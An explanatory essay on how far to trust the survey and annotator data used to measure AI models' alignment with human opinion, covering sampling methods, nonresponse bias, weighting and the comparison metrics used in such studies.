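# How far to trust the human data used to judge whether AI systems are aligned

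## How human answers are used to score an AI system

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, readily answer questions about religion, family and politics, many of which have no answer key. Researchers who suspect that a model's values are out of line therefore compare its answers with people's. The answers or labels they collect from people for this comparison are called human reference data. A claim of misalignment is a claim that a model's answers differ from those of a named group of people by more than they should.

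*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) points out that "alignment" has two meanings. Some researchers mean the training practice in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers those people prefer. Others mean how closely the opinions a model states match those of some population, which is what comparisons with surveys measure.

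### From a population to a headline

Pollsters have asked people in many countries whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares their answers with those of a model built by the AI company Anthropic. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent. Among survey respondents, 41.2 percent of Americans, 48.67 percent of Turks and 83.08 percent of Russians chose it. The researchers concluded from 2,556 such questions that the model's answers most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

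That model is long out of date, but the method is still in use, and it takes many steps to get from the Russian public's opinions to the conclusion.

A survey organisation cannot interview every Russian adult, so it draws a sample. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection, which lets statisticians calculate the error due to chance in who is selected. For a simple random sample of 1,000 people and an evenly split question, that error is about three percentage points either way. This figure does not include the error from missing people whom interviewers could never have reached or who refused to take part. The World Values Survey (WVS), a cross-national survey of values, has run in waves since 1981. Its latest wave has more than 1,000 respondents in each of 66 countries and regions, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models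 with Global Human Opinion* (2025).

WVS teams then translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15 percent of a country's population speaks as a first language, producing more than 50 translations. A translated word can be stronger or weaker than the original. An interviewer talks to the respondent and records each answer as a number, most often from 1 to 10 (Libovický, 2026, *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*). Respondents may adjust their answers to please the interviewer, and some people avoid the ends of a scale whatever the question. Their views may also have changed by the time a researcher compares their answers with a model's.

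Next, the researcher combines thousands of individual answers into one reference. Durmus and colleagues divide the number of people in a country who chose an option by the number who answered the question. Other teams weight respondents so that under-sampled groups count for more. Both methods reduce disagreement within a country to a single set of percentages, which Durmus and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a made-up example of how much an average can hide. Two groups are equally large, and 80 percent of the first and 20 percent of the second choose an option. A model that gives 20 percent for the first group and 80 percent for the second matches the overall 50 percent exactly, but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

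Testing the model also introduces errors. Survey questions assume a human respondent, so Libovický dropped items about income and health and changed "your life" to "human life" in others. As a result, the model and the people answered slightly different questions. Models also refuse to answer some questions. When Wightman and colleagues put questions from the European Social Survey to ten recent commercial models, refusals ranged from 0.8 percent of attempts for Mistral's large model to 20.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. To compare the models fairly, the researchers left out eight questions that at least one model would not answer. Most of those were about controversial topics or particular institutions, so the scores cover the less contentious part of the questionnaire.

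The wording of a prompt also affects a model's answers. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked twelve models ten questions from the WVS and its European sister survey, in thirty variants of tone and persona. For each model and question, they added the spread across random seeds to the spread across rewordings, then divided the sum by the spread between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, which means that about two times in five the noise was larger than the differences the comparison was meant to detect. Nine of the twelve were open-weight models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the figure may not hold for the largest current systems. However, the ratio also exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o, a much larger model.

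The democracy question also has a subtler mismatch, because it compares the share of Americans who chose an answer, 41.2 percent, with the probability that one model gives to that answer, 1.35 percent. Durmus and colleagues note that training on human feedback tends to concentrate a model's probability on a single option. Part of the 40-point gap may therefore arise because the model puts most of its probability on one option, while Americans are divided. After all these steps, the researcher still has to choose a formula for the distance and a sentence to describe the result.

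### Four kinds of human reference data

Values surveys such as the WVS support claims about whose outlook a model shares, for example that it answers like an American or like a graduate. Wightman and colleagues used European Social Survey data from 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They found that the models agreed more with richer and better-educated respondents and with those from more Western countries. Durmus's team had reported the same tilt three years earlier, using different questions and a single, much older model.

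Moral judgment datasets pair short scenarios with verdicts, and developers use them to claim that a model does or does not understand right and wrong as people see it. One widely used example is ETHICS, whose scenarios come partly from crowdworkers and partly from a Reddit forum (Johnson, 2026, *Measuring the Machine*).

Researchers use labels from crowdworkers, who are paid per task on online platforms such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, and from other recruited annotators to show that a model departs from ordinary judgment. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, wrote 2,262 everyday dilemmas and asked ten annotators to pick the better of two actions in each. Where the annotators largely agreed, some frontier models still recommended the opposite in 15 to 20 percent of cases. People like these annotators also supply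 much of the feedback that developers use to train models. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that the people who give this feedback are often unrepresentative of the world's population, and that many are crowdworkers, tech workers or university students. If similar people then provide the test labels, a model can score well by agreeing with the narrow group whose feedback trained it.

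A convenience sample is a group of people researchers studied because they were easy to reach, such as students, forum users or visitors to a website. The best-known example in this field comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Researchers have since used those choices to claim that models weigh lives differently from people in particular countries.

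A dataset can belong to more than one of these kinds. For example, ETHICS is a moral judgment dataset that crowdworkers helped to write, and its forum posts are a convenience sample.

### How many studies rest on the same surveys

Libovický lists 25 studies that used questionnaires to evaluate the values of language models. Nine use human data from the WVS. Three use the work of Geert Hofstede, who described national cultures along dimensions such as individualism, and three use the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a psychological test of which moral concerns matter most to a person. (One study appears under both the WVS and Hofstede.) Libovický labels the source of five more as "custom". One of these, the dataset of Durmus and colleagues, consists of 353 WVS questions and 2,203 from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, which brings the number of studies using the WVS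 to ten. Two others also draw on Pew, among them OpinionQA, an early comparison of models with American opinion. Altogether, 17 of the 25 studies draw on the WVS, Pew, Hofstede or the Moral Foundations Questionnaire.

Agreement between studies is weaker evidence when they rely on the same survey. Ten papers might compare ten sets of models with the World Values Survey (WVS) and all find a Western tilt, but they would contain far fewer than ten independent measurements of people's views. If the WVS misstates what Nigerians think, all ten papers will repeat the mistake, and their findings will look more consistent as a result. Wightman and colleagues used the European Social Survey partly for this reason. They also worried that the WVS questions and results were already in the models' training data.

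The studies differ much more in how they measure the distance between the AI system's answers and the human answers. Sixteen of the 25 name a method of comparison, and those 16 use eight different methods. The most common is simple accuracy, which five studies use.

### Turning two sets of answers into one number

Suppose a question has three options, "disagree", "neither" and "agree", which a researcher scores 0, 0.5 and 1. Among the people, 50 percent answer "disagree", 30 percent "neither" and 20 percent "agree". Of the model's answers, 20 percent are "disagree", 30 percent "neither" and 50 percent "agree".

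Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's answer matches the label, the single answer a dataset records as correct. If the label here is the majority answer, "disagree", the model scores 0 because its most likely answer is "agree".

The mean squared difference compares the people's average answer with the model's. The people's average is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.35, and the model's is 0.65. The difference is 0.3, and its square is 0.09. When there are many questions, the researcher averages the squared differences.

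The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of answers moved times how far they move. Here, 30 percent of the answers must move from "disagree" to "agree", which is the full length of the scale, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) numbers the options 1, 2, 3 and so on, then divides the distance by the number of options minus one, which also gives 0.3.

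The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly the model's distribution would serve as a forecast of the people's. For each option one multiplies the people's share *p* by the natural logarithm of *p*/*q*, where *q* is the model's share, and then adds up the results:

0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.458 + 0 − 0.183 ≈ 0.27 nats

A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

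These measures can rank models in quite different orders. The table scores the model above and two invented models against the same people's answers.

| Model's answers (disagree / neither / agree, %) | Accuracy | Squared difference of means | Normalised Wasserstein distance | KL divergence, people to model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 30 / 50 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.35 | infinite |
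| 60 / 10 / 30 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The model that always disagrees has perfect accuracy against the majority label but the worst score on every other measure. *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports the same problem in real models, which pick the option most people chose but get the proportion who chose it wrong. The model in the bottom row has a squared difference of zero because its mean is also 0.35, even though it predicts only a third as many answers in the middle as people gave.

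The value is infinite because the model gives no weight to answers that half the people chose. This happens easily in practice, because a researcher who samples a model twenty times may never see an answer that it would give once in a hundred. The researcher then has to assign that answer a small, made-up probability to keep the sum finite. Durmus and colleagues avoid this by using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and is always finite. For the 20/30/50 model, it is about 0.31, using base-2 logarithms.

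KL divergence also ignores the order of the options. Santurkar and colleagues imagine a question that everyone answers with "a great deal", where one model's answer is "a fair amount" and another's is "not at all". KL divergence scores the two as equally wrong, while the Wasserstein distance scores "not at all" as worse. But the Wasserstein distance assumes that the steps between options are equally large, and nobody has checked that respondents see "neither" as exactly halfway between "disagree" and "agree".

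A score can reward something other than resemblance. Wightman and colleagues measure the gap on the answer scale between each respondent's answer and the model's most common answer, divide it by the number of options, subtract the result from 1 and average. Their ten models score between 0.58 and 0.75 on the questions that all of them answered. A model would get the best possible score by giving the median answer every time, so a high score may mean only that a model is moderate.

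Whether a distance of 0.3 is large or small depends on what it is compared with, for example the distance between two groups of people on the same questions. On democracy and the economy, Americans and Russians are 42 points apart, slightly further than the model is from the Americans.

### Describing a model's views and prescribing them

Even if every step went well and 83 percent of Russians really do put a strong economy first, it does not follow that a model should say so 83 times out of 100 when Russians ask. It might do better to set out both positions, or to adopt whichever outlook the user requests. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls a model "Overton" pluralist if it presents the range of reasonable answers, "steerable" if it reflects a perspective on request, and "distributional" if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population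 does. A gap between the model's percentages and the population's is a fault in itself only if the goal is distributional.

The gap between what people think and what a model ought to say is a case of David Hume's is–ought problem. Facts cannot establish what should be done without some premise about what is good or right. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies this point to preference data. Someone who picks answer A over answer B may be acting on a deep commitment or a passing whim, or may have misread the options. The paper argues that more records of the same sort cannot settle what the person ought to have chosen. Better sampling or translation will not solve this problem either.

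Training a model to give answers people approve of can also make it worse at predicting what people do. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well 120 pairs of models predicted 10,050 human decisions in bargaining and other games of several rounds. Each pair consisted of a base model and a version with further training, usually towards answers that human raters approve of. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In one-shot games, where people stay closer to the textbook solution, the further-trained versions did better in about four comparisons for every one they lost. People bluff and retaliate in long games, and training for approval seems to teach a model to expect the conduct people endorse. This would be a problem for a social scientist who wanted a stand-in for human subjects, but not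 for a developer who wanted a courteous assistant.

Researchers can also ask people directly what AI should do. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026) reports a global survey in which more than 20 percent of participants in every country thought that generative AI should never represent some aspects of their culture. A model that matched these people's values perfectly might still do something they object to. This finding is still a fact about opinion, but it bears more closely on how a model should behave than answers to a question about democracy do.

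Most of the researchers who built the comparisons do not claim that models should match human answers as closely as possible. Durmus and colleagues say that they measure whether models over- or under-represent certain views and do not prescribe how models should reflect human values. Santurkar and colleagues call their dataset "a probe rather than a benchmark". They point out that closer agreement with some groups would mean matching racist views, and that no model can agree with both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) goes further by rejecting the matching of survey statistics as a test of cultural alignment. That seems right if the aim is to test a model's knowledge of a culture, since a model could accurately report what most Egyptians think about divorce and still answer differently when asked for its own view. But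 the objection is too strong if the aim is to learn which opinions a model gives millions of users by default.

Several researchers nevertheless hold that resembling humans is part of what alignment means. Sorensen and colleagues argue that AI systems should reflect human diversity because it is a desirable feature of societies, and that training towards the average preference treats real disagreement as noise. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, argue that where no standard of correctness exists, as with humour or social propriety, the spread of human answers is the only sensible thing to compare with. They asked 117 Prolific participants to answer items from nine benchmarks, and the participants agreed with the official label only 69.7 percent of the time on average, so a model with a perfect score would have disagreed with them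 on about three answers in ten. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with more reservations. It argues that without a theory of good moral reasoning, the only general way to check a machine's moral reasoning is against human judgments, which are often fallible.

Taubenfeld and colleagues take a middle position that is easier to defend. When people are divided, they use the comparison to describe how the model differs from people and leave open what the model should do. They think the difference matters because the models gave the same recommendation more than 90 percent of the time on average even when annotators split evenly, and a single model may advise millions of people. They argue that a model breaks a clear social norm if it recommends the opposite of what almost everyone agrees on.

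Sorensen and colleagues identify two problems with making resemblance to a population the goal. A model that copies a population will repeat its harmful opinions as often as the population holds them, and a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious population to copy. The argument from consensus avoids the first problem only if the consensus is decent. It also requires the consensus to be real, and a small sample is weak evidence of that. If nine of ten randomly chosen annotators prefer an action, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of their population that prefers it runs from about 56 percent to almost 100.

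## Check who was sampled in national values surveys

A paper that compares a model with "Russians" or "New Zealanders" is comparing it with one or two thousand people from each country. Whether they represent everyone else depends on how the survey team found them, who refused, and which places the interviewers never visited. The WVS publishes documents on this for individual countries, and they show that methods differ widely within a single wave.

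### How the main surveys choose people

The World Values Survey (WVS) aims to cover everyone aged 18 or over who has lived in a private household in the country for the past six months, whatever their nationality or language. *World Values Survey Wave 7 (2017-2022) Cross-National Data-Set* (Haerpfer, Inglehart and colleagues) gives the minimum effective sample as 1,200 for countries with more than two million people, 1,000 for smaller ones, and 1,500 for large, diverse countries such as China, Russia and the United States. The effective sample is the size of the simple random sample that would give the same precision, and it is usually smaller than the number of interviews. Argentina, Chile and Uruguay planned for less than the minimum. The WVS describes a full probability sample as "preferable" and leaves the details to each national team.

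The European Social Survey (ESS) is stricter. It accepts only probability samples, and interviewers may not substitute someone easier to find for a person who refuses. It covers people aged 15 and over in private households. In its eleventh round, in 2023 and 2024, the number of respondents ranged from 685 in Cyprus to 2,865 in Italy.

AI researchers use two kinds of Pew Research Center survey. One surveys its American Trends Panel and is the source of Santurkar and colleagues' questions. Pew recruited the panel's members by contacting randomly chosen U.S. households, and they answer mostly online. Counting refusals at every stage, typically only about 3 percent of the people Pew tried to reach answer a given survey. For the other kind, its surveys abroad, Pew hires local firms, which usually interview about 1,000 people per country. They telephone people in most rich countries and visit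 them at home in many others.

### One wave, several methods

Most countries in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey used face-to-face interviews. Australia used web and postal surveys, Canada and the Netherlands used web surveys, and the United States used web and telephone surveys. The New Zealand team posted questionnaires to people on the electoral roll, with up to four mailings to each, according to the World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in New Zealand*. The team expected too many older people and too few younger people to reply.

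Where no good list of people exists, interviewers often find households by walking a fixed route. *World Values Survey Wave 7 in Russia* describes randomly selecting towns, villages and electoral districts, then following a route within each district and trying to contact each household at least three times. In South Korea, interviewers knocked on doors and asked for the adult with the most recent birthday. *World Values Survey Wave 7 in South Korea* reports that they could hold the interview in the street or a café if necessary.

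The Argentine procedure is the loosest of these. According to *World Values Survey Wave 7 in Argentina*, the interviewer starts at the corner of a randomly chosen block, counts five households and tries the fifth. If that fails, the interviewer tries the sixth, the seventh and so on. Who is interviewed in the household then depends on age and sex targets from the census. The sample will match the census on age and sex, but its members may be unusual in other ways, because people who are at home and willing to talk replace those who are out or wary. Nobody can calculate an individual's chance of selection, so this isn't strictly a probability sample, although Haerpfer and colleagues use that term for the wave as a whole. Earlier World Values Survey rules banned replacements in countries with a full probability design but allowed other countries to use quotas.

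Myanmar's team also replaced households that refused or did not respond after three attempts. Its technical report, the World Values Survey's *Wave 7*, describes the areas the team missed more openly than most such reports do.

| Country | How the team found people | How people answered | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Systematic draw from the electoral roll | By post | People not on the roll |
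| Russia | Random draw of settlements and districts, then a walking route | Face to face | Prisons, military settlements, hospitals |
| South Korea | Selected areas, then door-knocking | Face to face, sometimes in public | Jeju Island |
| Myanmar | Random draw of townships and villages, then every third household on a route | Face to face | Four states with 9% of the population |
| Argentina | Random draw of areas, then a route with replacements and age and sex targets | Face to face | Prisons, hospitals and other institutions |

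These differences matter most for sensitive questions. A New Zealander who fills in a form alone has more privacy than a Russian who answers a stranger aloud. If the two countries differ on homosexuality or trust in the government, part of the difference may come from how the surveys were conducted. If a model's answers to these questions are closer to New Zealand's than to Russia's, that may be because they resemble what people write on a form.

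### People the surveys missed

In Myanmar, interviewers did not visit Kachin, Kayah, Chin or Rakhine. The team had planned to include Rakhine but replaced it with another region towards the end of fieldwork, because the army was fighting a local force there. A study that uses these data to judge a model's views on religious tolerance in Myanmar therefore includes no interviews from Rakhine, the home region of the Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority. The team also deleted some questions as too sensitive.

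Coverage can also change from one wave to the next. Pew Research Center's *Appendix C* (2023) lists the Chinese provinces that each survey left out. The WVS sampled areas with 85 percent of China's adults in 2007, 92 percent in 2012 and 98 percent in 2018. The 2007 survey left out Sichuan and Chongqing, among others, while the 2018 survey left out only Tibet and Xinjiang.

The effect of an omission depends on what share of the population is missing and how much those people differ from the rest. If adults in the omitted provinces differed from other adults by 20 percentage points on some question, leaving them out would shift the national figure by 3 points in 2007 (0.15 × 20) and by 0.4 points in 2018. The 2018 data are therefore a reasonable guide to the Chinese average in this respect, but they include no one living in Tibet or Xinjiang.

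Refusals are harder to assess than missing provinces. The research organisation NORC drew the American sample for the WVS from AmeriSpeak, its standing panel of households. NORC's project report, *World Values Survey* (2017), gives a recruitment rate of 34.4 percent and a retention rate of 94.7 percent for the panel. Of the 5,375 panel members sampled, 48.3 percent completed the survey. Multiplying the three rates gives an overall response rate of 15.7 percent. The 2007 WVS team in China reported a response rate of 78.6 percent.

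A low response rate does not necessarily make a survey wrong. Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska (2025), in *Against All Odds*, give the standard formula for the bias in a survey's average:

bias = Cov(*Y*, *π*) / mean of *π*

Here *Y* is a person's answer, *π* is that person's probability of taking part if selected, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. Suppose half of a country trusts strangers. If 18 percent of the trusting people take part and 13 percent of the others do, the response rate is 15.5 percent. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.18 − 0.5 × 0.155 = 0.0125, and the bias is 0.0125 / 0.155 ≈ 0.08. The survey will report that about 58 percent of people trust strangers, instead of 50 percent. A larger sample would reduce random error but not this bias. If both groups were equally willing to take part, the bias would be zero at any response rate.

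Jabkowski and colleagues used 776 European surveys from 1999 onwards to check whether falling response rates had made surveys worse. Response rates fell, but the measured bias did not grow. This is reassuring for the ESS, which contributed 231 of the surveys, but less so for data on values, because the researchers measured bias only in respondents' sex. About half of the people in households made up only of a married couple should be women, so a survey with many more women than men from such households has missed some husbands. A survey could pass this test and still miss people who distrust strangers. The researchers also excluded surveys that replaced people who refused, so their result does not cover procedures like those in Argentina and Myanmar.

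Earlier evidence is mixed as well. Two older reviews found that response rates were a poor guide to bias, while a more recent review of 69 papers found more bias where response rates were lower. It is more useful to ask whether the people who refused would have answered the particular question differently, as they quite possibly would if it were about trust, politics or religion.

### How large the sampling error is

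Even when everyone takes part, a different random draw would give a slightly different result. For a simple random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, the 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A simple random sample of 1,000 people has a 95 percent margin of error of 3.1 percentage points on an evenly split question. National surveys are rarely simple random samples. Interviewers usually visit several homes in the same village or district, and neighbours tend to resemble each other, so the tenth interview in a village adds less information than the first. Weighting also reduces precision. The design effect is the factor by which clustering and weighting increase the variance of an estimate. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 2 raises the margin from 3.1 to 4.4 points. For a subgroup of 100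 people, the margin is 9.8 points under simple random sampling and about 14 with a design effect of 2.

NORC reports a design effect of 1.77 for the American WVS, so its 2,596 interviews give about the same precision as 1,470 from a simple random sample, with a margin of error of 2.56 points. Myanmar's report gives a margin of 2.83 points for 1,200 interviews and a design effect of only 1.02, but according to the report, that design effect reflects the weights and leaves out clustering.

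The margin of error can be roughly corrected for clustering. For clusters of equal size, the design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of interviews per cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between neighbours' answers. The Myanmar team planned 12 interviews in each ward or village. If *ρ* is 0.05, the design effect is 1.55 and the margin of error is 3.5 points. If *ρ* is 0.1, which is plausible for questions about religion in a country where whole villages share the same religion, the design effect is 2.1 and the margin is 4.1 points.

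AI researchers sometimes use only a fraction of a survey's respondents, which makes the error larger. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) scored six models against 80 WVS respondents from each of 14 countries. With samples of that size, the margin of error on a single question is about 11 points for one country and about 15 points for the difference between two countries. The paper's overall scores are much steadier because they average over 31 questions and all 14 countries. Researchers would need the full dataset, which is free, to describe one country's answers to one question.

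### Weights and missing answers

Among the Americans who completed the WVS, 39.1 percent had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 30.7 percent of adults in official statistics. NORC's weights reduced the share to 30.4 percent. People aged 65 and over made up 13.1 percent of the sample, and weighting raised this to 19.4 percent, their true share.

Suppose 70 percent of American graduates and 40 percent of other Americans choose an answer. The weighted survey gives 49.1 percent and the unweighted survey 51.7 percent, a difference as large as the margin of error. The unweighted figure is higher because it counts too many graduates. Wightman and colleagues found that models agree more with better-educated people, at least in Europe, so ignoring the weights will probably make a model look more like the average American than it is.

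Weighting can't correct for everything. After weighting, 11.9 percent of the American respondents had household incomes of $125,000 or more, compared with 22.2 percent in official statistics. Weighting also can't correct for any differences in opinion between graduates who joined a survey panel and graduates who declined.

Some AI studies do use the weights. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) compared models with the weighted share of people on one side of each issue. They also repeatedly redrew samples from the human respondents and checked how well the results agreed. The correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 across countries, so even samples from the same respondents did not agree perfectly.

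Missing answers cause a similar problem. In the ESS, 14.9 percent of respondents did not place themselves on the left–right scale, and 13.2 percent did not say how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. Researchers usually drop these respondents and calculate percentages from the rest. If half of those who answered the first question put themselves on the left, the share among all respondents could be anywhere from 42.6 percent, if none of those who didn't answer are on the left, to 57.4 percent, if all of them are. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range is far wider than the sampling error.

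Dropping "don't know" answers also hides a real difference between people and models. If 40 percent of a population has no opinion on the United Nations and a model always gives one, comparing only the remaining answers misses that difference. A study should report the share of missing answers for each question, or at least check that its result holds without the questions that many people skipped.

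### Invented and shortened interviews

An interviewer paid for each completed questionnaire has a reason to invent some, so survey teams call respondents back. Gallup Korea telephoned 30 percent of respondents, partly to check that the interview had really taken place. The Myanmar team checked 30 percent of each interviewer's work, and the Argentine and Russian teams checked 20 percent of interviews. The World Values Survey strongly prefers interviewers with at least three years' experience, but about two thirds of those in Serbia were undergraduates, according to its document on that country. They had regular training and supervision, so this alone is not a sign of bad data.

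Call-backs catch an interviewer who invents everything, but they can easily miss one who cheats occasionally. If an interviewer invents two interviews out of ten and the office checks two at random, it has a 62 percent chance of missing both invented interviews. Checking three lowers that chance to 47 percent.

In 2016 Noble Kuriakose and Michael Robbins proposed a test for faked interviews that needs only the data file. It compares each respondent with every other and records the highest percentage of identical answers. They argued that matches above 85 percent should be very rare in genuine data and are a sign that someone copied an interview and changed a few answers. By this standard, about one in five of the more than 1,000 surveys they examined had a worrying number of near-duplicates. Researchers at Pew replied that genuine surveys can produce many such matches when the questionnaire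 is short, the questions offer few options or the population largely agrees.

A simple calculation supports Pew's objection for short questionnaires. Suppose two honest respondents have a 70 percent chance of agreeing on each question, independently of the others. With 20 questions, about one pair in nine will match on at least 85 percent of them, so nearly everyone in a sample of 1,000 will have a "near-duplicate". With 200 questions, fewer than one respondent in a sample of that size will have one. Honest matches will be more common in practice because real answers are not independent. A devout person, for example, gives similar answers to many questions about religion. The test is more informative for a long questionnaire like the WVS, but a fixed threshold of 85 percent cannot prove fraud. A cluster of near-duplicates from the same interviewer would be much stronger evidence.

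Jörg Blasius and Victor Thiessen describe a less drastic kind of cheating, in which an interviewer asks one or two questions from a long list and fills in the rest to match. They looked for response patterns that recur too often and found that the problem was much worse in some countries than in others. But bored respondents can also give repetitive answers, and people with simple, consistent views may do so honestly. Whatever the cause, the data contain less information than the number of interviews suggests, and differences between countries may partly reflect differences between survey firms.

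### What the surveys offer

Most of these faults are visible only because the surveys document them. The *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* (2024) combines the WVS with its European sister survey and covers 92 countries. GESIS, a German social science institute that archives survey data, provides it with the questionnaires, weighted results for each country and a table matching the questions in the two surveys. A sceptical reader can remove Argentina, apply the weights, or keep only countries without replacements to see whether a claim about a model still holds.

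The WVS has also surveyed more than 120 societies, many of which have few other surveys of values. Researchers can check a strange result against earlier waves if those covered the same places. It would be hard to find a better source for claims about the public in many countries, though the ESS is better for claims about Europe.

### Whether a national average is a fair reference

Even with a perfect sample, it would be unclear whether comparing a model with "the average Swede" makes sense. Some survey researchers hold that values vary much more within countries than between them. Others think nations strongly influence their members' values, more than demographic differences or shared religion do.

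Wightman and colleagues tested how much people's agreement with AI models depends on their country. They asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek each ESS question 20 times in English, then scored every respondent's agreement with each model's most common answer.

If a respondent answers 4 on a five-point scale and the model answers 2, the score is 1 minus the gap between the answers divided by the number of options, or 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A person's overall score is the average over the 45 questions that all ten models answered. The scores slightly overstate agreement because the formula divides by the number of options rather than the largest possible gap, so answers at opposite ends of a five-point scale score 0.2 instead of 0.

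Agreement was highest for Sweden and lowest for Bulgaria, with an average gap of 0.09 across the models. That is a little under half a step on a five-point question, and larger than the gap between any two groups within a single social trait. Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, the lowest-scoring religious groups. People who felt comfortable on their household income scored 0.0385 higher than those who found it hardest to manage, and women scored less than 0.01 higher than men.

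The differences between countries barely shrank when the researchers reweighted each country's respondents so that all 30 countries had roughly the same social make-up. They did this to test whether Sweden, for example, might score higher than Bulgaria simply because it has more graduates and fewer poor people. The standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.0231 to 0.0228 for DeepSeek V4.

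They also measured how much of the variation in individual scores they could predict for people whose data they had held back:

| What the prediction used | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Country alone | 7.3% (Mistral's large model) to 27.8% (Claude Opus 4.6); 15–22% for the other eight |
| All 15 social traits, without country | About the same as country alone, or less |
| Country and social traits together | 27.8% (DeepSeek V4) to 42.8% (Claude Opus 4.7) |

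Country is therefore worth knowing, and social traits cannot replace it. But even with country, education, income, religion and a dozen other facts about a person, every model leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. Some of this variation is noise in the answers and some is ordinary disagreement between people with similar traits, and a national average hides nearly all of it.

The result also depends on the questions. Country explained much less for the GPT and DeepSeek models and Mistral's medium model on the 21 questions about personal values, such as how much a person cares about adventure or tradition, than on the full set. The full set also covers issues like gay adoption and European unification, where national politics and media probably have more influence. A national average is therefore a better reference for opinions on public issues than for personal values.

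Other studies could usefully copy how this one handles error. When the researchers resampled only the respondents, DeepSeek V4's score had a 95 percent interval of 0.608 to 0.609. When they also resampled the model's own answers, the interval widened to 0.594 to 0.650. They conclude that a particular score means little but that the differences between groups of people are stable. The first interval is probably slightly too narrow even as a measure of the error from sampling people, because resampling respondents one at a time ignores the clustering in many national samples.

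For the pooled results, the researchers applied the ESS weights that correct each national sample, but not those that adjust for population size, because they did not want large countries to dominate. Greece, with 2,757 respondents, therefore counts for more than France, with 1,771. This does not distort comparisons between countries, but the overall score does not describe the average European.

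One could replace the national average with averages for narrower groups, such as Swedish graduates or Bulgarian Muslims, but smaller samples have more sampling error. Wightman and colleagues left out combinations of country and social group with fewer than 30 respondents. Even with 30 respondents, the margin of error on an evenly split yes-or-no question is plus or minus 18 percentage points.

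## Check who took part in volunteer and convenience samples

A volunteer sample consists of people who put themselves forward, whereas survey organisations select their respondents and lose some to refusals. Volunteer samples are cheap, and some are so large that researchers are tempted to treat them as representative of people worldwide.

### Why size does not cure self-selection

As with refusals, a larger sample does not reduce the error from self-selection. If half of a population would answer "yes" to a question and those people are twice as likely as the rest to take part, two thirds of the participants will say "yes". That is an error of 17 percentage points, about as large as the typical error of a random sample of nine people (0.5/√9 ≈ 0.17). With ten million participants, the result would still be wrong by 17 points, but the usual formula would give a margin of error of only 0.03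 points.

Researchers can rarely measure this kind of error because they don't know the true answer. COVID-19 vaccination is an exception because US health authorities counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) used those counts to check three online surveys. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overstated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave overstated it by 14 points. The polling firm Ipsos had recruited its panel from a random sample of postal addresses, and its survey was off by 4.2 points with only about 1,000 responses per wave.

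The researchers explain the result with this formula:

error = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *σ*

Here *N* is the size of the population, *n* is the number of people who answered, *σ* is the standard deviation of the answers in the population, and *ρ* is the correlation between taking part and giving a particular answer. In a random sample *ρ* is close to zero. If 250,000 of about 255 million American adults respond, half of all adults are vaccinated, and *ρ* is 0.01, the error is 0.01 × 31.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.16, or 16 percentage points. In this example, even a correlation as small as 0.01 means that vaccinated people are nearly twice as likely to respond as unvaccinated people. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April 2021 the Facebook survey estimated the national vaccination rate no better than a random sample of fewer than ten people would have.

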